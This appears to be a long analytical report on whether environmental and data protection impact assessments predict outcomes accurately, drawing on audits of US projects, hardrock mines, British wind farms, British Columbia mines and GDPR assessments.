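Culhane's separate ratings for four kinds of impact give only weak support to the reasonable expectation that assessors predict physical quantities, such as noise or water temperature, better than effects on wildlife and communities.

| Kind of impact | Impacts rated | Rated "close" | Within range of a vague forecast | Bottom rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
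| Physical | 53 | 19 (36%) | 12 (23%) | 8 (15%) |
| Biological | 33 | 8 (24%) | 9 (27%) | 2 (6%) |
| Economic | 65 | 9 (14%) | 15 (23%) | 4 (6%) |
| Social | 88 | 29 (33%) | 28 (32%) | 6 (7%) |

Physical forecasts were the most often "close", but they were also the most often clearly wrong, probably because errors are easy to see in a forecast that gives a figure. Social forecasts were close about as often, though nearly a third of them passed only because they were vague. Economic forecasts did worst, and in 11 of the 65 cases the team found no clear sign of the effect the assessors had predicted. Culhane warned that the differences between the averages were small compared with the spread within each group.

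The biological figures are the least informative. Of the 1,105 forecasts, 169 concerned living things, but only 7 used a biological measure, such as a count of animals. Culhane's team looked for figures on what had happened to plants and animals and obtained them for 9 impacts. Lincoln Smith (1991), in *Environmental impact assessment*, found the same gap for life in rivers and seas, where scientists usually had to predict effects without testing the predictions afterwards. The low failure rate for biological forecasts may therefore mean only that hardly anyone measured the outcome.

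Forecasts of easily measured quantities can still be wrong for reasons unrelated to the physics. Graham Wood (1999), in *Post-development Auditing of EIA Predictive Techniques*, measured the gap between forecast and outcome at three sites and modelled what might explain it. He pointed to early decisions about the assessment's scope and to uncertainty about how conditions would have changed without the project. Even a perfect model of road noise will give the wrong answer if the assessor leaves out a road or expects traffic to stay level when it is about to double.

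Forecast accuracy may depend more on whether an impact was controversial than on its type. In Culhane's audit, forecasts of impacts disputed before approval had the lowest average accuracy, and none was rated "close". Decision-makers most need these forecasts, because impacts that are easy to predict are rarely disputed. Predictions about promised safeguards did best, with 22 of 35 rated "close", perhaps because safeguards are largely within the developer's control.

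Accidents are even harder to forecast. Donald Hunsaker and David Lee, also writing in the Environment Canada volume, compared forecasts with real accidents at four American energy sites. At West Hackberry, an underground oil store in Louisiana, assessors had expected only local fires. In September 1978 a blowout there released 72,000 barrels, killed a worker and burned for six days. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, officials had estimated that a large loss of cooling water would expose people within 50 miles to a combined radiation dose of about 1,100 person-rem (the sum of every person's dose). After the 1979 accident, several groups' estimates of the actual dose ranged from 300 to 3,500 person-rem and averaged 1,900.

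Hunsaker and Lee thought the second match remarkable, though they doubted the low probability that the officials had given for such an accident. A single accident can't settle whether that probability was too low, since unlikely events do happen. They also left out every site where assessors had forecast an accident that never happened, so their method can test how well assessors describe accidents that occur, but not how often they raise false alarms. On the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline, they found a harm that no one had listed. Workers cleaning up one spill trampled the oily tundra so heavily that Hunsaker and Lee judged the trampling at least as damaging as the oil.

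### How few audits there are

These conclusions rest on very few studies, most of them old. The 29 impact statements Culhane studied were about 0.3% of those that American agencies had written by 1980. EIANZ says that only "a handful" of studies have examined predictive accuracy and that their results are mixed. It adds that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate or underestimate its size.

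The audits outside Britain and America are even smaller. Bailey and Hobbs, in *Environmental auditing*, found encouraging accuracy in the predictions they could check for artificial waterways in Western Australia, but they could not check many others because monitoring data were missing. Molefe, in *Effective Impact Prediction*, a master's dissertation from Johannesburg, examined two coal power stations and a hydroelectric scheme belonging to Eskom, the South African power company. She found that 85% of the predicted impacts had occurred, and that 9% of the impacts that occurred had not been predicted.

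Molefe's study is unusual in reporting both false alarms and missed harms. She suggests the two are connected because assessors may list a great many impacts to avoid being caught leaving one out. If so, they miss fewer harms by making the list longer, which makes it harder for officials to pick out the impacts that matter. She relied on audit reports, aerial photographs and interviews, and mostly judged whether an impact occurred at all. All three projects were still under construction.

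In 2006 an official of the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed comparing the forecast and actual effects of 20 completed transport projects. The proposal, *Comparing Actual Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, says there was "limited or no information" on the accuracy of predictions made under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), 36 years after the act became law. The study would have taken less than a year and cost under $250,000. AASHTO, the American association of state transport departments, listed the proposal in its database, which now marks it as archived.

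No study since 2020 has matched the scale of the British study of 2000. There are narrower studies of mines, bats at wind farms and the promised benefits of coal projects, as well as the lockdown comparison. In much of the recent research that sounds like auditing, researchers grade the assessment reports without checking their forecasts against outcomes. Radzuan and Martin (2024), in *An evaluation of air quality impact prediction performance*, took 20 of the 3,431 Indian reports approved for large projects from 2015 to 2022 and scored how completely they identified, estimated and planned for air pollution. They didn't compare any forecast with later air quality. Muspitasari (2024), in *Environmental Assessment Follow-up in Energy Infrastructures*, still notes a reluctance to assess projects after the event.

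The evidence is old, so it is uncertain how well it applies today. Assessors now have better models and more data than they had in the 1970s, so their forecasts of noise or air pollution may well have improved, but nobody can say by how much without new audits. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* points out that weather forecasters, by contrast, compare each forecast with the actual weather and improve their models accordingly.

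### Forecasting or ritual?

The audits give some support to using assessments as forecasts. Most of the forecasts that could be checked in the British study were roughly right, outcomes rarely contradicted the forecasts outright in the American one, and both studies found few complete surprises. An EIS on an ordinary road will probably cover most of the important kinds of effect. It is a much weaker guide to how large those effects will be, since only about three in ten of the forecasts that Culhane checked were clearly close.

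The audits also support much of the sceptics' view that assessment is a ritual. Assessors seldom gave numbers, described most impacts as insignificant when they rated them at all, and did worst where people disagreed. Clark, Bisset and Tomlinson concluded that formal statements had predicted impacts no better than the evidence for a project without one. That project was Cow Green, a reservoir in northern England, and they took its predictions mostly from evidence that witnesses gave to Parliament. They judged 14 of its 27 predictions accurate (52%), against 30 of 50 (60%) for three projects with formal statements. The gap is small, but samples this size could hide a real difference, and hard questioning in Parliament may have improved the witnesses' predictions.

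Culhane's team recorded 15 further cases in which an agency had carried out a promised safeguard and only one in which it had not. Many of these promises were modest. In the Massachusetts harbour, for example, most of the explosions shook the nearest house less than half as much as the Corps's blasting limit allowed. The agencies' own records were also a main source of evidence. Still, this is more follow-through than one would expect if, as sceptics argue, assessments were only paperwork for getting approval.

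None of these audits reports how often serious harm followed each kind of forecast, so the sceptics' main claim remains untested. Culhane found 25 impacts smaller than forecast and 10 larger, but these totals are hard to interpret because the 25 include both economic benefits that fell short and harms that were milder than forecast.

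## Whether the errors understate harm: mines, wind farms and promised benefits

Culhane's totals mix different kinds of effects, so studies of a single kind show more clearly whether assessors tend to make projects look better than they turn out to be. Researchers have compared forecasts with results for water pollution at American metal mines, bat deaths at British wind farms, and jobs and taxes at mines in British Columbia. In each case, most of the errors made the projects look better. Self-interest is one explanation, but the same pattern can arise when nobody is trying to mislead.

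### Water pollution at American mines

Metal mines can pollute water for decades. Many ores contain sulphides, minerals that form acid when air and water reach the broken rock. The acid dissolves metals such as copper and zinc, producing polluted water called acid drainage. Many gold mines also use cyanide to extract the gold. Much of the pollution comes from tailings, the fine wet waste left after processing, which companies store behind dams or in lined ponds.

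In *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (2006), the mining engineer Jim Kuipers, the geochemist Ann Maest and colleagues checked American assessors' forecasts of this pollution. They identified 183 major metal mines that had operated since 1975, of which 137 needed a review under NEPA. They spent about 16 months collecting 104 review documents on 71 of those mines. They then chose 25 mines and compared the forecasts for them with later water measurements, mostly from government files.

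At 19 of the 25 mines, mining raised pollution in streams or groundwater above the legal standards. Two other mines also had water that exceeded the standards, but natural conditions may explain it.

Most of the documents gave two forecasts of the harm, one without safeguards and one with them. The table compares both with what happened to streams and other surface water.

| Forecast of harm to surface water | Standards broken | Standards met | No data on outcome |
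|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards: low | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Without safeguards: moderate or high | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Without safeguards: no forecast | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| With safeguards: low | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| With safeguards: moderate or high | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| With safeguards: no forecast | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 15 mines that broke the surface-water standards, 11 had forecast a low impact with safeguards. That count could be 10 or 12 depending on which review is used, because some mines had several reviews with different forecasts. The study's summary gives four of the 15 as having forecast a low impact without safeguards, but its counts for those 15 mines add up to 16, and the mine-by-mine list supports three.

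Of the 18 mines with a reassuring forecast and a known outcome, 11 (61%) broke the standards. Among all 22 mines with a known outcome, 15 (68%) did. A regulator therefore learned very little from a forecast of "low impact with safeguards", since those mines were almost as likely to pollute as the group as a whole.

Seven mines stayed clean as predicted, in good part because of where they were. Five had no permanent stream nearby and did not discharge into one, and three of those five were in the California desert. At Castle Mountain, one of the desert mines, groundwater was about 600 feet down. The evidence that Castle Mountain and American Girl, another desert mine, had stayed clean came from telephone calls to the state water regulator.

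Some of the 11 missed harms are also less clear-cut. At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, assessors in 1996 forecast no effect on three named watercourses. Later samples from one of them exceeded the limits for copper and mercury. Nobody had identified the source, but Kuipers and colleagues assumed it was the mine and counted the forecast as wrong. Lone Tree in Nevada mostly kept to its discharge permit, but the regulator fined it for a few breaches. If both forecasts were counted as correct, nine of the 18 reassuring forecasts would still have failed. The study records whether a mine broke a standard but not how badly, so Lone Tree counts the same as Twin Creeks, another Nevada mine, which discharged water with up to ten times the permitted arsenic or dissolved solids.

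The error is clearer at the Greens Creek mine in Alaska, where assessors tested a single sample and concluded in 1988 that the tailings would not produce acid. In 2003 a new assessment, based on a computer model, forecast that the tailings would stay alkaline for at least 500 years. By then, less than 20 years after the mine opened, some of the water draining from the tailings was already mildly acidic and had raised levels of zinc and other metals.

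The results for groundwater are similar. Mining broke the standards at 13 mines. Assessors had forecast a low impact with safeguards at 10 of these, but a low impact without safeguards at only two. Nine mines developed acid drainage, and at eight of them assessors had forecast a low risk or did not mention the problem.

Earthworks, an American group that campaigns against damage from mining, sponsored the study. Officials and industry consultants reviewed parts of it, though not every example, and most of the evidence came from the agencies' own documents. Access to data had a more direct effect on the sample, because the team chose mines partly for their easily obtained water records, and mines with known pollution tend to have more records. Kuipers and colleagues tried to correct for this by including mines without notable problems, but the sample may still overrepresent polluting mines.

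About 61 of the 71 mines with documents had operated, which leaves 36 outside the detailed study. In the best case, assessors forecast a low impact at all 36, and neither those mines nor the three without outcome data ever broke a surface-water standard. The low-impact forecasts would then have been wrong at 11 of 57 mines, or 19%. The true rate among large American mines is probably between 19% and 61%.

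### The assumption that safeguards will work

Forecasts that assumed no safeguards were more accurate. At nine of the 15 mines that polluted surface water, assessors had predicted a moderate or high impact without safeguards, but they predicted one with safeguards at only two. They had often recognised the danger but expected a liner, drain or treatment system to remove it.

Kuipers and colleagues found that safeguards had failed or were missing at 16 of the 25 mines. At nine, a liner leaked, a dam gave way or tailings spilled. At four, the company tried to neutralise acid-forming rock by mixing it with other rock or keeping it apart, but this did not work. At three, the safeguard was inadequate or the company never installed one. Grouse Creek in Idaho had both a liner and drains beneath its tailings, but cyanide still reached the groundwater and nearby streams.

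Assessors had also misjudged the rock at 11 mines and the movement of water at six. These errors overlap with the failed safeguards, because a company that underestimates how much acid its rock will form will also add too little neutralising material.

No mine had run field or laboratory studies of how much its safeguards would improve the water, and the forecasts seemed to rest on unstated assumptions or professional judgement. Singh, Lerner and colleagues found the same practice in other countries when they read 68 recent impact statements from seven places, including Brazil, Queensland, and England and Wales. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (2020) reports that 13 of the statements judged impacts both before and after safeguards. In those 13, the assessors decided that 425 of the 447 significant impacts with a planned safeguard (95%) would no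 longer be significant once the safeguard was in place.

None of the 68 statements assessed both how well the safeguards would work and how uncertain that was. Some of the promised measures were qualified by phrases such as "to the extent possible" or "where feasible". Singh and colleagues also looked at nine mines at risk of acid drainage. Most of the assessments stopped within four years of the mine's planned closure, although acid drainage can last for decades or centuries. The researchers didn't measure outcomes, so they can't say how many of the 425 impacts became serious. They also suggest that assessors may have found few significant impacts without understating harm, because the process may stop harmful projects before assessors reach this stage.

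Relying on safeguards pushes forecasts toward understating harm, even when the assessor is honest. Suppose that untreated waste would add 100 units of pollution to a river, a sound liner would cut this to 5, and the legal limit is 20. Suppose also that one liner in three tears and lets through 60 units. An assessor who forecasts 5 has given the most likely result, but the average over many such mines is about 23, and a third of them will break the limit. A liner can do much worse than planned but hardly any better, so a forecast based on the plan can be far too low but never much too high.

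Hindsight may partly explain why forecasts without safeguards did better. For each mine, Kuipers and colleagues recorded the highest risk given in any review, including some reviews done after the pollution had started. At three of the nine mines with a correct warning, the first review had forecast a low impact or given no forecast, so the warning came from a later review.

The forecasts without safeguards also predicted that three mines would exceed the standards, but all three stayed within them. Some of these may not be errors, because the forecasts assumed no safeguards and the safeguards may have worked. Two of the three mines were in deserts, where the dry climate may explain more of the result than the safeguards do.

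A cruder method sorted the mines better than either forecast. Kuipers and colleagues picked out 13 mines that were close to surface water or discharged into it, and whose rock had a moderate or high potential to form acid or release contaminants. Eleven of the 13 broke the surface-water standards, compared with four of the other nine with known outcomes. The rule therefore flagged 11 of the 15 polluting mines and 2 of the 7 clean ones, which gives it a score of about 45 percentage points on the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. The forecasts with safeguards score about 15. The rule was derived from the same mines it sorts, so it would probably do less well on new ones, but it uses only information that was in the assessment documents.

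### When approval depends on the forecast

NEPA lets an agency approve a project even if it expects serious harm, but other laws limit water pollution. In *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, Maest, Kuipers and colleagues (2006) report that nearly all the documents they read forecast acceptable water quality after safeguards, and that the agency generally could not have approved the mine without that forecast. The main exception was water in the mine pit, which some states' rules didn't cover.

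The rule gives the company, and any assessor it pays, a strong reason to forecast a result below the limit. If the first calculation comes out too high, the company can redesign the mine, abandon it, or assume a more effective liner. Changing the assumption is by far the cheapest option, and it may be years before anyone checks it. An engineer who believes that a liner stops between 80% and 99% of leakage can choose 95% in good faith, and might not have needed to choose a figure if the limit had been looser.

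The McLaughlin gold mine in California shows that assessors can forecast harm correctly when the forecast won't block the mine. They openly said that tailings would permanently degrade the groundwater beneath the site, where the water was already poor and the mine obtained an exemption from the usual groundwater standard. They were right about the tailings but wrongly expected that waste rock would do no such damage. Of the 13 mines with groundwater breaches, McLaughlin was the only one that Kuipers and colleagues credited with a correct forecast.

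Refusing projects that are predicted to do harm also affects which errors anyone can see. Imagine 100 proposed mines, of which 50 would pollute. The assessors have no stake in the result and judge 80% of each group correctly. They clear 10 of the polluting mines and 40 of the clean ones, and the regulator refuses the rest. The 50 mines that open include 10 missed harms but no false alarms, because the 10 clean mines wrongly judged to be polluting never opened. Every visible error therefore understates harm, although the assessors made 10 mistakes in each direction.

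This could explain why the errors at American mines are all in the same direction, but it can't easily explain how many there were. In the imaginary case, the regulator turns away half the applicants and only 20% of the all-clears fail. Of the 137 American mines that needed a review, companies withdrew five after going through the process. In the seven places that Singh and colleagues studied, agencies had rejected 4% of the projects and approved 78%, with the rest still waiting. So few refusals could not have hidden many false alarms, unless companies drop many doubtful projects before they apply.

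### Bats at British wind farms

Wind turbines kill bats, which the law protects in Britain and many other countries. Before building a wind farm, British developers usually commission an ecological assessment, and surveyors may use acoustic detectors to record bats flying over the site. Under British planning rules, authorities should refuse permission if a developer can't avoid, reduce or compensate for significant harm, so the forecast matters for approval here too.

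In 2016 Lintott, Richardson and colleagues compared wind farms' impact assessments with the number of dead bats found at the sites, in *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*. They had already surveyed 46 British wind farms for casualties in a separate study, and obtained the assessments for 29 of them. In 18 of the 29, the assessors had either decided that the site needed no bat survey or surveyed it and concluded that there would be no significant effect on protected species.

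The paper says that nine of the wind farms with the lowest forecast risk had more than one bat death a month. It also says that half of "these sites" had casualties, at rates from one to 64 bats a month between July and October, and that 97% had bat activity. It isn't clear whether "these sites" means the 18 sites or all 29. The 97% fits only the larger group, as 28 out of 29, but the nine sites with regular deaths are half of 18.

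Not all of these cases clearly contradict the forecast. An assessor who expects no significant effect may mean that the local bat population will survive. One or two deaths a month might be consistent with that, but the forecast would be very hard to defend if 64 bats died each month.

Lintott and colleagues also ranked the 29 sites by forecast risk and by bat deaths. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.36, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. More bats tended to die at the sites that had looked riskier, but there were many exceptions. With only 29 sites, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to above 0.6, so the assessments may have been nearly useless or moderately informative. Lintott and colleagues cite one earlier study, from North America, which found that bat activity recorded before construction did not significantly predict deaths afterwards.

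Here too, at sites where assessors had identified a significant risk, the measures they recommended did not prevent deaths, and one of these sites had the highest death rate of all. But without similar sites that lacked the measures, nobody can tell whether the measures reduced the number of deaths.

Lintott and colleagues suggest several reasons for the poor forecasts. Bat activity varies greatly between nights and places, so a short survey can easily miss it. Surveyors also usually work from the ground, although the danger is at blade height. Longer surveys or detectors on tall masts might solve both problems, but nobody had yet tested whether detectors at blade height would predict deaths better.

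A better survey would not help if the turbines change what bats do. For example, a surveyor might correctly record two bats a night over a bare hilltop and forecast a low risk. After the developer builds the turbines, insects might gather around the towers and attract 40 bats a night. The forecast would be wrong because the surveyor assumed that the turbines would not change the bats' behaviour.

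Some evidence supports this idea. *Increasing evidence that bats actively forage at wind turbines* (Foo, Bennett and colleagues, 2017) covers a 75-turbine wind farm on the southern Great Plains of the United States. Bats make a rapid burst of calls just before they catch an insect, and the researchers recorded these bursts beside the towers from all six species known at the site. They also examined the stomachs of about 70 dead bats from the two species that the turbines killed most often. Most stomachs were full or partly full, and the insects most abundant at the turbines were also common in the bats' diet.

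So the bats were probably feeding near the turbines when they died. Foo and colleagues could not tell whether the turbines had attracted the bats, because they did their fieldwork after the wind farm opened and did not know how many bats fed there before. They also list other possible attractions. Bats may mistake a tower for a tree or for water, and some roost on turbines.

If animals change their behaviour once a project is built, counting them more carefully beforehand will not remove the error. Assessors would need to learn from existing turbines in similar places, or wait to see what happens. Lintott and colleagues recommend searching for dead bats even at sites where the assessment found no risk. They also describe automated systems in mainland Europe that stop turbines based on the weather and bat activity recorded after construction. Relying on monitoring in this way suits bats because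 an operator can stop a turbine within minutes.

### Jobs and taxes that did not arrive

Officials weigh a project's benefits against its harms, so overstating the benefits can affect their decision in the same way as understating the harms. For example, they may approve a mine for its promised jobs even though it will damage the habitat of an endangered animal.

*Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited three coal mines in endangered caribou habitat in British Columbia and found that they delivered 59% of the forecast jobs and 34% of the forecast company taxes. The audit covered the Willow Creek, Wolverine and Brule mines from 1999 to 2019, according to CTV News (*B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*). The Mining Association of British Columbia replied that the information was "outdated" and gave an inaccurate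 picture of the industry.

A later audit, *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), partly addresses the objection that three mines are too small a sample. It covers 27 mines that received environmental approval in the province from 1995 onwards and should have opened by 2022. Thirteen had never operated. Average production was about a quarter of the forecast across the 24 mines with usable data, and about half across the 11 of those that had opened.

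Eight of those 11 mines fell well short of their forecasts, and none exceeded its forecast by more than 5%. The other three, Huckleberry, Kemess South and Brucejack, came within about 6%.

The data on jobs and taxes are much more limited, because companies don't have to report employment at each mine and often combine the taxes of several mines. The audit could compare jobs at only four mines that had opened, where employment was about half the forecast on average. One of them, Mount Milligan, employed about 11% more people than forecast. Among the mines that had opened, only Brucejack had usable tax figures, and it paid 7% of the forecast. Data are easiest to find for mines that never opened, since their jobs and taxes are zero, so averages that include them fall especially far below the forecasts.

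Honest error may explain much of the shortfall. The most common reasons for delay were economic, such as falling metal prices. Ruby Creek, a planned molybdenum mine, stopped construction during the 2008 financial crisis. Forecasts based on full operation will also be too high on average, because a mine can't produce much more than its equipment allows but can easily produce nothing. The audit's method widens the gap by counting years of delay as zero and ignoring anything a mine produces after its forecast closing date. Willow Creek and Wolverine both operated past their forecast closing dates, so some of their benefits came late.

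Even so, the people who approved these mines seem to have received figures that assumed each mine would run as planned. Over 40% of the 27 mines had closed temporarily, for an average of nine years. A company could use that record to include interruptions in its production forecast, but it has little reason to, because no government agency systematically checks whether the promised benefits arrive (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025, *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector*).

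### Honest error or self-interest

The direction of errors is a limited test of whether forecasts are honest. Honest forecasts would overstate and understate harm about equally only if actual harm could fall above or below the forecast by similar amounts, and if projects forecast to cause serious harm also went ahead. Neither condition holds for mines. When safeguards don't work as predicted, they mostly work less well, regulators can't approve a mine whose forecast harm exceeds the limit, and production can fall much further below the forecast than it can rise above it.

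Some of the American documents omitted harm that had already happened, which is harder to excuse. At Jamestown, a gold mine in California, assessors wrote in 1991 that any effects on groundwater would be insignificant. They did not mention that sulphate, nitrate and arsenic in the groundwater had exceeded drinking-water limits by 1990. Sulphate below the waste-rock dump rose from 50 milligrams per litre in January 1990 to 2,600 in May 2003.

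The public ended up bearing the cost. Before the mine closed, the company sold much of the land to Tuolumne County, which took on its liabilities and cancelled a $3 million insurance policy for the clean-up. The state water regulator later sued the county over the pollution.

At the Ray copper mine in Arizona, the operator reported at least 19 spills of hazardous material between 1990 and 1993. A 1999 impact statement on a land exchange for the mine did not discuss the pollution that earlier operations had caused. It said future effects on water were likely, but nobody could describe them until the company had a detailed plan. The statement's narrow purpose may explain part of the omission, but uncertainty about the future can't, because the pollution was already on record.

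The broader audits suggest that forecasts don't always understate harm. In Culhane's audit, which covered many kinds of project, outcomes rarely contradicted the forecasts outright. The more serious failures came where a project had to stay under a legal limit and could do so only if an untested safeguard worked for decades, and neither condition applies to a school forecast for a housing estate.

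Auditors could more easily tell bias from honest error if assessors stated the chance that each safeguard would fail. Kuipers and colleagues make a similar recommendation, that each impact statement consider how likely the safeguards are to fail and what would follow, and name backup measures in advance. If assessors gave liners a 5% chance of leaking and a third of them leaked, auditors could see the error in that estimate, whatever the law required in the overall forecast.

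## Data protection impact assessments: what is known about their foresight

Kuipers and colleagues wanted mine assessors to consider how likely each safeguard was to fail. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already requires people who assess data systems to judge how likely each harm is. That should make their forecasts easier to check than most environmental ones. But organisations publish few data protection impact assessments, and researchers don't seem to have compared them with what happened later.

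### What Article 35 requires

Article 35 of the GDPR sets out the duty to carry out a DPIA. Suppose a city's transport authority wants to issue smart cards that record every journey by passengers with a disability pass.

The authority first has to decide whether it needs an assessment. The law requires one if the authority's use of the data is "likely to result in a high risk to the rights and freedoms" of people (quoted in *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox*, Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026). Regulators have turned this test into checklists. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, under a law that runs parallel to the GDPR. Its checklist has nine criteria, including sensitive data, large scale, vulnerable people, new technology and systematic monitoring. Most institutions that decided against an assessment told the EDPS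 (2020) that fewer than two criteria applied. The smart card would meet at least two, because a disability pass reveals something about a person's health and the authority would record journeys on a large scale.

The authority then describes the system, including which data it collects, why, and who can see them. It also has to show that it needs the data. According to *EDPS DPIA Survey 2024* (García Sánchez, 2024), this means showing that no less intrusive method would work and that the disadvantages for people don't outweigh the benefits. If the authority only wants to know how many discounted journeys people make, it can count them without storing anyone's route.

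Next, the assessor rates each risk by its likelihood and its severity for passengers. Harm can occur when something goes wrong, such as a thief copying and publishing the journey records, or when the system works as planned, such as a clerk being able to see that a passenger visits the same clinic every week. The assessor might rate the theft as unlikely but severe, and the loss of privacy to the clerk as likely but moderate. The GDPR doesn't prescribe a rating method, so two assessors can use different scales for the same system.

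The assessor then chooses measures against the risks, such as deleting routes after a month, and judges how much risk would remain. If the authority can't reduce a high risk enough, Article 36 requires it to consult the data protection regulator before starting. The authority must also review the assessment whenever the risk later changes.

The judgement about the remaining risk is the forecast with the most at stake, because the regulator is brought in if the rating is "high" but not if it is "medium". An assessor who is unsure whether clerks will obey an access rule therefore has a reason to assume they will, much as American mine assessors had a reason to trust their liners.

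### Proposed changes

The EU had not changed these duties by late November 2026, but it was negotiating changes. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR and several other laws. National regulators now keep their own lists of the kinds of processing that need an assessment. The Omnibus would replace these with a single EU list, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary by lawyers at the firm Lydian. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, would prepare the list and the Commission would adopt it. In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed a common list but objected that the Commission could alter it on its own.

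The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that talks between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. On 19 November, a coalition of civil society groups, unions and academics was still urging legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for the sake of simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

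Assessors can already use a common template, which the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) presents as voluntary. National regulators were to adopt it after a consultation that ran until June 2026, either as their only standard or as a model for their own templates. If assessors across Europe filled in the same fields, researchers who could obtain their ratings could compare them far more easily.

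Another part of the Omnibus would make forecasts harder to check. Organisations would have to report a data breach to the regulator only if it was likely to put people at high risk. Regulators would then hear about fewer of the less serious breaches, including those in systems that an assessor had rated as fairly safe.

### What researchers have studied

*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough review of research on these assessments. It covers studies of privacy impact assessments in real organisations, a category that is older than the GDPR and includes the DPIA. The search in November 2023 found 746 records, and the review ended with 45 studies. It describes none that compared assessments with later breaches, complaints or fines. Hansen and colleagues don't mention one either when they discuss related research in their 2026 paper.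 Such a study may exist outside the databases that Iwaya and colleagues searched, or may have been done since then, but the people who work on DPIAs don't appear to rely on one.

Thirty of the 45 studies collected new evidence, and 28 of these used qualitative methods such as case studies and interviews. Only four were quantitative, and all four used surveys, which can show what practitioners think of their assessments but not whether the forecasts came true. Experience papers, in which people describe their own work, were also common. Staff of Nokia, Siemens and Vodafone wrote three of these about their own companies and may have had reasons to present the work favourably. Iwaya and colleagues also found that most of the qualitative studies didn't explain how the researchers had analysed their data.

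These studies give some support to both the process view and the sceptics. Some practitioners said that an assessment makes a project team justify the data it collects while changes are still easy to make. Others described assessments that organisations carried out after they had fixed the design, or completed and then "put on a shelf". One account describes tension over the final report when a client wanted to hide the main problems from potential critics. These accounts show that both kinds of assessment exist, but not how common each one is.

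A few studies come closer to the question of foresight. Iwaya and colleagues, citing work by Friedewald and others, report that assessors overlooked risks outside normal operation, such as the police gaining access to the data, and gave low priority to risks to employees. Hansen and colleagues describe a case study that tried out an assessment method twelve times in small and medium-sized companies. It suggested that the method could help managers and developers make decisions, but it also showed that assessments took a lot of resources, that members of the assessment teams had trouble communicating, and that the results could conflict with the company's interests. These findings concern how well companies could carry out an assessment, not whether its forecasts later proved right.

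### How organisations carry out assessments

The EDPS has twice collected and read assessments from EU institutions. In 2020 it received 40 replies to its questions but only 17 finished assessments, partly because the duty to carry them out was little more than a year old. The assessments ranged from 5 to 55 pages, and the EDPS thought five pages too few for a meaningful assessment.

By 2024 the institutions had completed 242 assessments. García Sánchez reports that 41 of the 72 institutions surveyed had done one or none, while three had done more than 20 each. The EDPS analysed 79 assessments and found "lots of box-ticking". In 37 (47%), the assessors had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights, and 15 lacked content that the law requires. Only three recorded that anyone had consulted representatives of the people whose data the institution would use.

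Many assessors relied too heavily on methods from information security. Those methods are good at finding ways an outsider could steal or corrupt data, but they don't cover how the institution might harm people with data it legitimately holds. An assessment of a smart card, for example, might include several pages on hackers but nothing on how clerks could use the data against cardholders.

Other faults would make the forecasts hard to check even if the EDPS published them all. Many assessors gave risks a numerical score without explaining how they arrived at it. If an assessor scores the risk of a leak at 6 out of 25 and the data then leak, nobody can tell whether the score was wrong, because nobody knows how often a risk scored 6 should occur. Some assessors identified a risk when deciding whether to do an assessment, then left it out of the assessment itself. In one case, the section on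 safeguards referred to "possible measures" without naming any.

The EDPS also received fewer requests for consultation than it had expected. Several institutions said they had never consulted it because their measures had always reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This may be true, since much of their processing concerns recruitment, staff and office computing. But this kind of claim failed most often at American mines, and the only evidence for it here is the institutions' own judgement. The 79 assessments can't show how often institutions should have consulted the EDPS, because it asked only for cases in which they had decided not to.

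In 2020, one of the data protection officers who advise the institutions told the EDPS that the risks were "toned down" or the measures chosen for the institution's convenience, and that nobody recorded these decisions. Others called the assessments very useful, and one said they had helped managers think through their plans and identify risks. In both surveys, the EDPS found the best results where the form gave written instructions and made people explain each box they ticked, which suggests that a better form can reduce box-ticking.

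All this evidence comes from public bodies supervised by a single regulator. To learn about other organisations, Hansen and colleagues surveyed DPIA participants in March and April 2025 and received 29 usable replies. Seventeen (59%) rated their organisation's results as good or very good, and one rated them as poor. The respondents were volunteers recruited largely through professional networks, so they probably cared more about the subject than most.

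They also had little feedback on which to base that opinion. Only seven of the 29 (24%) said that a security breach would lead their organisation to review the assessment, and two said their organisation never reviewed assessments. More than half reviewed them at least once a year, so some would still review the assessment after a breach. But an organisation can most easily compare the written forecast with an actual harm just after a breach, and most respondents did not list a breach as a reason for review.

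### Assessments set beside later events

Regulators' decisions are the nearest thing to an audit of these assessments, because each one starts from something that happened. Dewitte (2024), in *The Many Shades of Impact Assessments*, reviewed 177 decisions on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires organisations to build data protection into the design of their systems. The decisions came from 26 regulators in 24 countries and were issued between the GDPR's entry into force and the end of 2023. In the largest group, regulators criticised a missing or inadequate risk assessment.

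In one of these decisions, a Polish waste company had printed a list of the addresses of people in quarantine with confirmed COVID-19. The regulator reprimanded the company because its risk assessment had left out the human factor, which the regulator called "one of the sources of risks". This is the clearest example of a missed harm, because the assessor had apparently never considered this kind of risk. It was also easy to foresee, since the safety of a printed list depends on the people who handle it.

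When a child switched to a business account, Instagram made the child's contact information public. Ireland's Data Protection Commission concluded that Facebook, which owned Instagram, had failed to "properly take into account" the risks to child users. This finding doesn't show that a written forecast proved wrong, because Facebook could have either rated the risk too low or never assessed it. These two failures call for different remedies. The service exposed the information by working as its designers had intended, so an assessor who thought only about hackers would have missed the risk.

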